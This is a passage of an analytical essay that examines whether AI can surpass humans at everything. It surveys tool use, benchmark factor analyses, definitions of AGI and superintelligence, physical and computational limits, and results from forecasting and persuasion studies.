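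QUEEN also shows that developers can add a skill without overwriting old ones. In the first stage of training, Bhaskar and colleagues kept all existing parameters of Leela and the language model fixed. They trained only some new symbols for pieces and squares and the connection between the two models. A company could in principle add separate connections for chess, proteins and laundry to the same general model. Each would take up memory, but training one would not damage the others.

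Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception for systems with specialised parts. Such a model would fall under it, so their claim about proteins and laundry doesn't rule the model out.

### General models that use specialists as tools

A general model can run a specialist system instead of having the specialist's ability itself. If a user asks for the best move in a chess game, the model can translate the position into the notation a chess program uses, run the program and report its answer. Together they choose moves as well as the chess program does alone. The general model only has to recognise when it needs the program, give it the right input and interpret the output.

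Test scores often leave out what a model can do with tools. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did not let their models use tools because they wanted to measure the models' own strategic ability. That is sensible for their purpose, but the scores underestimate what someone could do with the same model and a free chess program.

A general model could likewise send a protein sequence to AlphaFold and an instruction to a robot that folds clothes. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly suggest combining the strongest specialists into larger systems. To the user, though, the model and its tools would be a single system that does both jobs well. Tool use therefore supports their view that specialised components are valuable, but makes that view much less important to the question of what one system can achieve.

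A general model can use a specialist system as a tool only if someone has already built it, so tools don't help with a new task unless the general model can build the specialist itself. The general model also has to describe the problem correctly, which is harder when the problem is a patient's unclear symptoms than when it is a chess position.

Some tasks need both general and specialised knowledge. A chess program provides a move, a numerical evaluation and a likely continuation, but no explanation of why the move is good. A language model that receives only this output may produce a false explanation. To avoid this, Bhaskar and colleagues connected a language model internally to Leela's chess network, but the combination played worse than Leela alone. Running Leela as a separate program would have preserved its full strength but given the language model less information for its explanations.

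### Can a larger system gain both accuracy and generality?

Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, offer a simple model of the trade-off between accuracy, generality and simplicity:

S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β

where

- A is accuracy, or how closely a system's outputs match reality;
- G is generality, or how wide a range of tasks it covers;
- S is simplicity, which falls as the hidden complexity of the system and of the organisation that runs it rises;
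- α and β are positive numbers that determine the shape of the trade-off.

If S stays the same, A can rise only if G falls. But a more complex system has a lower S, so A and G can both rise.

For example, if α is 2 and β is 1, then A² + G² = 1 − S. A small specialist with an accuracy of 0.7 and a generality of 0.1 has a simplicity of 0.5. A much more complex general system, with a simplicity of 0.11, could have an accuracy of 0.8 and a generality of 0.5, which beats the small specialist on both. However, a specialist as complex as the general system, with a generality of 0.1, would have an accuracy of about 0.94.

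The model can therefore explain how GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT at most financial tasks even if specialising helps. It also implies that a specialist as complex as GPT-4 would have done even better at finance, but this is an assumption rather than a finding. The formula has no term for how learning one task can improve a system's performance on another. If learning to program improves financial reasoning, a broader system might be more accurate than a narrower one of the same complexity.

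Hasan and colleagues drew their curves to illustrate the idea. They didn't estimate α or β from data or give a way to measure generality on a scale from 0 to 1. Their main example compares two models that differed in many ways at once, and the specialist was better at finding names. Their mathematical model consistently describes how a trade-off could exist while systems improve at everything, but it doesn't show that this trade-off exists or how severe it is.

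*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for narrow systems. It argues that for a fixed computing budget, a system's reliability multiplied by the number of domains it covers can't exceed a maximum that rises with the budget. If the maximum were 10, a system could be completely reliable in 10 domains, or right half the time in 20. But even if the rule is true, a larger budget would allow both more domains and higher reliability.

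Leitão Filho and colleagues call this rule a conjecture that has not yet been formally proved. Their example is a model with 37.5 million parameters that only analyses how beams bend under a load. Its training data came from validated physics calculations, and its outputs always had the correct structure. Such a model could be useful to an engineer who needs a cheap and predictable system. But a general model could run the same physics calculations as a tool, and correctly structured outputs don't show that the specialist model's numbers would be any better.

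## Whether "smarter than humans at everything" is coherent

One can compare two chess programs by counting the games each wins. Anyone who compares a machine with humans at everything has to account for tasks where the machine does better and tasks where it does worse. Kelly calls this comparison meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions.

### Better on every dimension

Suppose that examiners mark a human expert and three machines out of 100 in three subjects. With invented marks, the results might look like this:

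| | Mathematics | Medicine | Negotiation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 60 | 70 | 50 | 180 |
| Machine P | 90 | 75 | 55 | 220 |
| Machine Q | 70 | 95 | 65 | 230 |
| Machine R | 95 | 99 | 30 | 224 |

P and Q each beat the human in every subject, which economists call dominance. Both therefore rank above the human however much weight each subject gets.

P and Q are incomparable. Q has the higher total, but if mathematics counts double, P leads by 310 to 300. R and the human are incomparable too. An employer who cares four times as much about negotiation as about either other subject should hire the human.

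Kelly's objection therefore works for R but not for P or Q. Dominance also doesn't depend on ability having natural units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, which makes it hard to say how much smarter P is than the human. But even if only the order of the marks means anything, P is still ahead in all three subjects.

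*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly published by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the same point with baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit. The reply says that every centre fielder in the major leagues is far better than its author at all of these, and so is better at the position. It adds that all five of Kelly's claims could be true and superintelligence could still exist, because superintelligence only has to outperform people. If intelligence does have many dimensions, the reply predicts that machines will overtake people on one dimension after another, with no single moment when they become smarter.

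A reader replied that everyone knows which skills a centre fielder needs, but nobody has such a list for intelligence. This is a good reason to doubt any claim that a machine has surpassed people at everything, since its truth depends on the list. The claim is still meaningful, because once people agree on a list of tasks, a machine either beats them at every one or it doesn't.

Beating people at every task gets harder as the list of tasks gets longer. Suppose a machine has a 99% chance of beating people at each of 1,000 tasks, and the results are independent. It should win at about 990 of them, but its chance of winning at all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. This is a good reason to define superintelligence as requiring only "virtually all" tasks. But someone then has to judge which failures matter. A machine that lost at only ten tasks could still be inferior in practice if one of them was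 learning from its mistakes.

### One number for each model

Mixed results are less common when abilities rise and fall together. Human abilities do so to some extent, a pattern called the positive manifold, and researchers have looked for it in language models. They take many models' scores on many tests and look for the one number per model that accounts for the most variation in the scores. If it accounted for all of the variation, a model's number would determine all its scores, and no two models would have mixed results.

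Three studies found that one number, or factor, accounts for most of the variation: Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
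| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The usual figure for humans is 40 to 50%. Ilić and Gignac think their own figure may be too high because their tests were more alike than those given to people.

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *ADELE technical blog* attributes disagreements between such studies partly to changes in which models researchers test.

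The research organisation Epoch AI uses the pattern to rank models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 tests into a single number. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes that each model has one level of ability and each test one level of difficulty, so the ranking itself is not evidence that intelligence is one quantity. But the index predicts individual scores well, which it would not do if abilities were unrelated.

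Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed models' benchmark scores, allowing for more than one dimension. The main dimension accounted for about half the variation in scores. A second, barely distinguishable from noise, mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models were relatively good at long tasks on a computer and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics.

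A single number summarises ability much less well when the comparison includes humans. Most people find certain abstract puzzles easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, whereas many models show the opposite pattern. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* (2026) therefore gives people and models separate scores for four kinds of ability. By August 2026, the best models had outscored every group of people, including committees of experts, on science questions, but experts were still ahead on the puzzles.

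These estimates are rough because 94% of the possible test-taker and test pairs had no score. The science tests also reward broad recall more than research ability. On one chemistry test, people with a relevant PhD scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. Even so, the reversal shows that a strong general factor among models doesn't mean humans and machines can be measured on the same scale.

### Why scores rise together

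Newer phones tend to have better cameras, faster chips and longer-lasting batteries, but no single property of a phone causes all three. Manufacturers improve each one separately because customers want them all.

Epoch AI considers a similar explanation for AI. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do many things. The test scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards the differences between Claude and other models as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

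Krakauer tried to remove the effect of general progress. For each test, he calculated the score expected from a model's release date, then analysed only how far each model scored above or below it. The main factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so the passage of time explains part of the pattern but not most of it. The rest could still have common causes other than a single ability, because models of the same age differ in size and budget, and most learn from much the same text.

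Krakauer also found that after he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative. Most of this is a result of arithmetic, so it is weak evidence of trade-offs between abilities. If a teacher subtracts each pupil's average from all their marks, a pupil who is above zero in one subject has to be below zero in another. With five tests that count about equally, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their average. Models that did unusually well at competition mathematics also tended to do well on hard science questions, but less well on school arithmetic and short programming problems.

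Krakauer suggests that the general factor may be breaking up as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. Its share was 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% among those released since September 2024. However, the second group contained only four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm the change.

Machines could come to dominate humans in either of Epoch AI's two worlds, but the costs would differ. If abilities are separate, developers have to pay for every improvement on every task, and Epoch AI expects progress to remain broad only while they can afford to pay for all of it.

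### Two leading models in September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model of that name in September 2026, calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compared it with its main competitor, from Anthropic, on nine tests. These are five of them:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench Science) | 64.6% | 52.6% |
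| Office workflows (AutomationBench) | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Difficult academic questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2) | 72.6% | 72.9% |

Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Fable is better at everything, so which is more intelligent depends on how much weight each ability gets. Astra leads 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable leads 167 to 164 on a version that covers only software engineering, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

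A different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, shows how much the choice of tests affects a ranking even when the models stay the same. When Astra came out, Fable led 66 to 61. Four days later, the company added new tests and dropped one on which models had stopped improving, and Fable's lead shrank to 57 to 55. Three days after that, it added two more tests and the models tied at 53, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*.

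A new model can be worse than its predecessor at some tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra did slightly worse than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of economically valuable tasks. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

### Strange intelligence

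The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a general account of such unevenness. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Measuring it with one number would require dividing all possible tasks into types, weighting each type and combining the results. They argue that any such scheme is arbitrary. A system might score 3.56 on one scheme and very differently on another that is just as plausible. The simplicity weights in the Legg-Hutter score are one such choice.

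They call an intelligence "familiar" if it resembles ours and "strange" if it doesn't. AI is the strangest intelligence people have met, because it did not evolve, has no body to keep alive and processes information in unfamiliar ways. They expect it to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

Image-recognition programs, for example, can give the wrong answer when researchers alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. This counts against the conclusion, which critics often draw, that the programs never understood what they were looking at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes with optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

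The same reasoning limits what we can infer from impressive results. A person with a high IQ score is likely to be good at many other things because those abilities tend to go together in humans. They may not go together in a machine, so a language model's IQ score is poor evidence of what else it can do.

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, AI may never go through a stage where it is roughly like a person. They take from the philosopher Susan Schneider the warning that anyone who waits for that stage before preparing for more powerful systems could be caught off guard.

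They also think AI is much more likely to greatly surpass humans in some areas and fall short in others than to surpass them in virtually all areas. Their reason is that humans and machines will probably keep different strengths as long as their designs differ. But a machine's abilities can be uneven and still all exceed people's. Machine P in the table, for example, leads the human by 30 marks in mathematics and by only 5 in the other subjects. To show that humans will keep an advantage somewhere, one would have to identify an ability that developers can't raise above the human level.

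### Three charges against definitions of AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues say that a definition of AGI should describe something feasible, be consistent and allow people to measure progress. They find that each of seven definitions fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

They call a definition infeasible only when they think it demands strong performance on too many tasks. They are right about a system that has to excel at every computable task. But they also call a Google DeepMind proposal infeasible, and it asks only for human-level performance or better on a wide range of tasks. Humanity as a whole already performs such a range at expert level with finite resources, so finite resources alone can't make it impossible.

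They make the same charge against Legg and Hutter's sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments. But that sentence defines a measure of intelligence, and a measure can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of the scale.

A definition can call a system general and still limit it to what humans do, or to work that people pay for. This is inconsistent only if "general" means "unlimited". Customers don't expect a general store to sell everything. If an author specifies which tasks the definition covers, they can drop the word "general" without changing the goal.

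Goldfeder and colleagues' third objection to OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is that testers would need an endless and growing list of tasks. But testers can use a sample, as opinion pollsters do. If a system beats people at all of 300 tasks chosen at random from a long list, testers can be about 95% confident that it would beat them at 99% or more of the whole list. Agreeing on the list is harder, and SAI, the alternative Goldfeder and colleagues propose, has the same problem.

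Testers could weight the tasks in OpenAI's definition by how much people are paid to do them, but pay changes as machines take over work. Arithmetic was once a paid occupation, and now it costs almost nothing. They could avoid this problem by using wages from a fixed year.

### DeepMind's superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues solve a similar problem by restricting the technology the experts can use. Their superintelligence has to beat tens of thousands of experts who are given ten years but only the technology of 2010. Without this restriction, the experts could in theory build a superintelligence and let it do the task, so no machine could ever beat them.

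The definition is consistent because it doesn't claim to cover every possible task. However, "outperform" should mean doing better wherever there is room to do better. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, so a machine can only match them or be quicker.

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument doesn't show that such a system is infeasible. Suppose 20,000 experts do 200,000 years of work between them. If copies of an AI were as good as the experts and worked at the same speed, 200,000 copies could do as much in one year, provided the task could be divided among that many copies and didn't depend on slow experiments. Genewein and colleagues count such a collective as a single system, so the definition doesn't require one network to be the best at everything.

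The definition's biggest weakness is that it is hard to test. Nobody can hire 20,000 experts to spend ten years on each task, or make them forget what people have learned since 2010. Testers could instead use problems that whole research fields have failed to solve, but these are hard to find outside subjects such as mathematics, where people can check the answers.

It is much easier to show that a system is not superintelligent. If small teams of ordinary experts beat it in several important fields, it can't be better than tens of thousands of them. In METR's tests, for example, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A few more results like that would rule out a claim of superintelligence.

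Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence would do no better with help from a large group of people than on its own. They rejected it partly because it could suggest that people would be obsolete, even though people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

Their definition of AGI, a system at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, is easier to test because people can take the same tests. But people can disagree about which tasks "most" should include. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that at Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might one day look back on it as the first AGI. The organisation behind the ARC puzzles replied that a near-perfect score on its latest test did not prove AGI, because the puzzles leave out much of the complexity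 of the real world.

Of the goals these definitions describe, only excelling at every computable task fails outright. Matching or beating humans on a stated range of tasks withstands all three objections, although a definition of this kind still needs to specify which tasks count and how many failures are acceptable.

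## How far above human performance the limits lie

A machine can outperform people at a task only if people fall short of the best possible result. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, but they fall far short at long division. Most tasks lie between these two. Physics and logic limit every machine, but the task itself often sets a much lower limit.

### Physical limits

Genewein and colleagues list several limits that no superintelligence could escape, without giving figures. Three of the physical limits are extremely distant:

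- Nothing travels faster than light. A signal in one of the fastest nerve fibres takes about 1.5 thousandths of a second to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time.
- Bekenstein's bound limits how much information fits into a given space with a given amount of energy. For an object with the size and mass of a brain, the bound is about 10^42 bits. The connections in a human brain probably store somewhere around 10^15.
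- Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation is about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter.

The fourth, Landauer's principle, matters more to engineers because it concerns energy. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

E = k × T × ln 2

where

- E is the energy in joules;
- k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin;
- T is the temperature, about 300 kelvins in a warm room;
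- ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

This gives about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. With the same power, a machine at room temperature could erase up to 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith compared several ways to estimate how much computing a machine would need to match the brain. He thought that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough, and that 10^13 to 10^17 was plausible. One operation, such as multiplying two numbers, can erase many bits. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, then 10^15 operations per second erase 10^18 bits per second, and the limit for 20 watts is about 7,000 times higher.

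This comparison is rough. Carlsmith's range is wide because nobody knows how much of the activity in a neuron matters for thinking. Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in theory use even less energy.

Current chips are nowhere near the physical limits of computing. NVIDIA's 2022 H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second on 700 watts, or about 3 × 10^13 for every 20 watts, which is roughly the power a brain uses. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, the brain is about 35 times as efficient. But a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. More computing only helps, though, if a machine has a good way to use it.

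### Logic and hard problems

Some problems have no general method of solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. For example, a program could search for an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as the even number 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3, and stop when it finds one. Whether it will stop depends on whether such a number exists, which mathematicians have studied for centuries. Kurt Gödel had already proved that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved from those axioms.

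These limits apply to people too. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can simulate, which might give people an advantage. But most researchers assume, as Genewein and colleagues do, that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process with finite resources.

Other problems are solvable but may take impossibly long. Goldfeder and colleagues use planning as an example in arguing that agents must specialise. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that planning, in a standard general form, is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. If these problems are harder than the ones computers can solve quickly, as most computer scientists believe, every planning program will take impossibly long on some large problems.

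That result applies to the worst case. It leaves open how common the difficult problems are, and how much harder it is to find the best plan than a good one. Suppose a robot has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Finding the shortest plan is very hard in the worst case. But the robot can put every block that is out of place on the table, then build the new stacks. Each of these blocks has to move at least once in any plan, and the robot moves it at most twice, so the easy plan is never more than twice as long as the best one.

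Computers can sometimes find the best solution too. Finding the shortest route through many cities is another problem that is very hard in the worst case. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists. More generally, Genewein and colleagues point out that good approximate solutions often take far less computing than worst-case bounds suggest.

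Many of these bounds also depend on conjectures. One such conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, is that the worst-case computing time for certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it. These may well contain mistakes, but nobody has proved the hypothesis either.

Cryptography is an exception, because its designers look for problems whose typical cases are hard. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A superintelligence might have no better way to find the key, but it could still steal the key or exploit a flaw in the software that uses it.

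Genewein and colleagues admit that none of these limits makes it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. Predicting that requires examining the task.

### Games

In his slides on AI as a "normal technology", Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess, where people are limited by their lack of computing power. He says the limit in writing is intrinsic to the task, and the limit in medical research is missing knowledge.

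In games, the upper limit on performance is perfect play. In 2007, after running computations on and off since 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts (checkers) ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the leading player of the 20th century, was already close to perfect. By the usual count, he lost only seven games in a 45-year career.

Chess has more than 10^44 possible positions, and nobody has solved it. Researchers have worked out the correct result only for positions with seven pieces or fewer. From the normal starting position, the best programs draw almost all their games against one another, so computer tournaments start games from openings that favour one side. The draws suggest that the programs are close to perfect, although two programs that shared a weakness would also draw.

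People are much further from perfect play. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top*, when chess programs first overtook the best humans, a one-pawn handicap was enough for the humans to win, but programs can now give away the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns. The essay's author admits to knowing nothing about chess, but if the figure is right, top human play is at least that far from perfect.

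Go programs can also beat the best players after giving them a head start. In 2018 the program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, after he started with two extra stones. But Go programs are clearly not perfect. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program with a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to look for weaknesses.

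### Weather

For decades, meteorologists have thought that nobody will ever forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days.

Better measurements reduce the initial error, but Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that they can't keep extending how far ahead weather forecasts are useful. Small weather systems change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster. Suppose that perfect measurements of the largest systems made forecasts useful for eight days, and that including each smaller size of system added half as much time as the one before. The total would be 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 and so on, which never reaches 16 days.

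Those figures are invented, but detailed models have given similar answers. One study found that cutting the initial error to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other studies put the limit at 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

For each of 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim ran the weather model GraphCast from the recorded state of the atmosphere and compared the forecast with the actual weather. They traced the errors back through the network and changed the starting data slightly to reduce them. They repeated these steps many times for each starting time.

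The corrections were about as large as typical errors in weather data, and they reduced the average error after ten days by 86%. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim tuned the data to match a longer period of 32 days. By a common standard, those forecasts were useful for 27.5 days, and they retained some skill for 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the weather it is supposed to predict. The corrections may make up for faults in GraphCast as well as in the data. When Vonich and Hakim gave the corrected data to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

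Vonich and Hakim checked whether blurring accounted for the improvement and found that it didn't. Blurring was another concern because, as *GraphCast* (2022) explains, the model's training encourages it to blur its forecasts when it is uncertain.

The experiment is good evidence that the two-week limit is less certain than meteorologists thought, at least for large weather systems. It does not show that a superintelligence could find the right starting data in time. A real forecaster would have to get that data from better instruments or a better analysis of the measurements.

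### Why forecasts of events have a ceiling

Forecasters of elections and wars often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone could know. A forecaster who says 70% scores an average of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Nobody can do better on average, so 0.21 is the irreducible error. A forecaster who says 60% scores an average of 0.22. Being wrong by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the average score, so it takes many questions to distinguish a good forecaster from an excellent one.

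With better information, the 70% might become 90%, and the lowest possible score would fall to 0.09. Some uncertainty would probably remain whatever anyone measured. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that one state of the world can lead to several different futures. This argument doesn't show how close people are to the limit.

The essay in Astral Codex Ten tries to estimate how far the limits lie above human performance. It starts with a 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues, which compared prediction markets, where people bet on events, with a simple statistical model. The markets were only 3% better at forecasting sport and 6% better at forecasting film revenues. Reeves takes this as a sign that little room for improvement remains.

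The essay replies that sports leagues use rules such as salary caps to keep their matches unpredictable. World events are easier to predict. Professional forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while the markets in the sports study beat it by 0.04.

The essay then makes three guesses about how well the best possible AI could forecast, based on how much earlier advances improved forecasting and chess. If a market full of expert forecasters gave a 50% chance to an event that went on to happen, this AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the guess. The essay describes some of its inputs as napkin maths, so these figures only illustrate what moderate room for improvement over humans would look like. It puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%.

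### AI against the best human forecasters

*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* called geopolitical forecasting an "algorithm-unfriendly domain", and until recently people were clearly ahead. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots in four quarterly tournaments. The professionals led every time, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), although one lead was small enough to be due to chance. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its professionals by the middle of 2027.

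Other tests suggest the gap closed sooner. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

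The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI is being compared with superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges this weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

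On some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that by August none of 527 forecasters had reliably beaten that price. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. Parity between them on these questions may therefore mean only that both stayed close to the market price.

In the summer of 2026, AIs competed against people on live questions in the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants. In the results on 5 September, AIs took first, second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. It was the first time an AI had won, but the outcome of a single tournament depends a lot on luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had already compared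 such results to exhibition matches.

The same author estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. AI forecasters may therefore be much faster and cheaper than human forecasters even if they are no more accurate. But experts interviewed for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

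AI is about level with the best individual forecasters on ordinary questions. This doesn't show where the limit is, because an improving system would reach the human level whether or not it could go further. Human forecasters also had room to improve. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead.

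### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. This table shows how many points each group of humans moved opinions, compared with a chat about something neutral, and how much further AI moved them:

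| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, none of the human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

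The AI's main advantage was the amount it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, those that made more claims persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

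This suggests that expert humans may already be close to the limit for conversation at human speed, or at least that current AI is no closer to it. An AI's advantage might be smaller in speech, because nobody could follow 294 words delivered in a second, but a great deal of persuasion happens in writing.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

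Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiments also involved strangers whom the researchers paid to take part. A friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than either group, and people who would not volunteer for such a conversation may react differently.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has done

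According to a comment quoting them on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes their predictions in these areas as already false or soon to be.

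That verdict is premature for forecasting, because the results show that AI has roughly matched top individuals but has not meaningfully outperformed them. People did better in Metaculus's comparisons of teams, which come closest to testing the prediction, although the latest is more than a year old. A test of today's best systems against a team of superforecasters with simple software would be much more informative. But AI has improved quickly, and if it keeps improving at the same rate, the prediction will turn out to be wrong.

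AI clearly outperformed trained humans at persuasion, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether it can persuade people to act against their own interests. Changing your mind about a policy isn't usually against your interests. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs money, but the amount is tiny, and many donors are glad to help children. Trying to persuade people to hand over their savings would be a proper test, but researchers could not ethically run it.

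The prediction as worded has held up better than the reasoning behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI could not be much more persuasive than trained humans. But in written conversations, an AI moved opinions about 40% further than coached debaters did. They could fairly answer that most of this effect faded, and that scams and propaganda depend on reaching people as well as on arguing well.

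### Tasks that have to wait

Genewein and colleagues also list the time that real experiments take as a limit, because some experiments are too complex to simulate. In January 2020 Moderna finalised the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, after trials. A machine that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days.

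How long a trial takes depends partly on how quickly volunteers develop the disease. The main trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine had about 43,000 volunteers. In less than four months, 170 of them had caught Covid-19, which was enough to show that the vaccine worked. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia might take ten years. More volunteers would make the results more precise, but would not speed up the discovery of a side effect that appears only in the eighth year.

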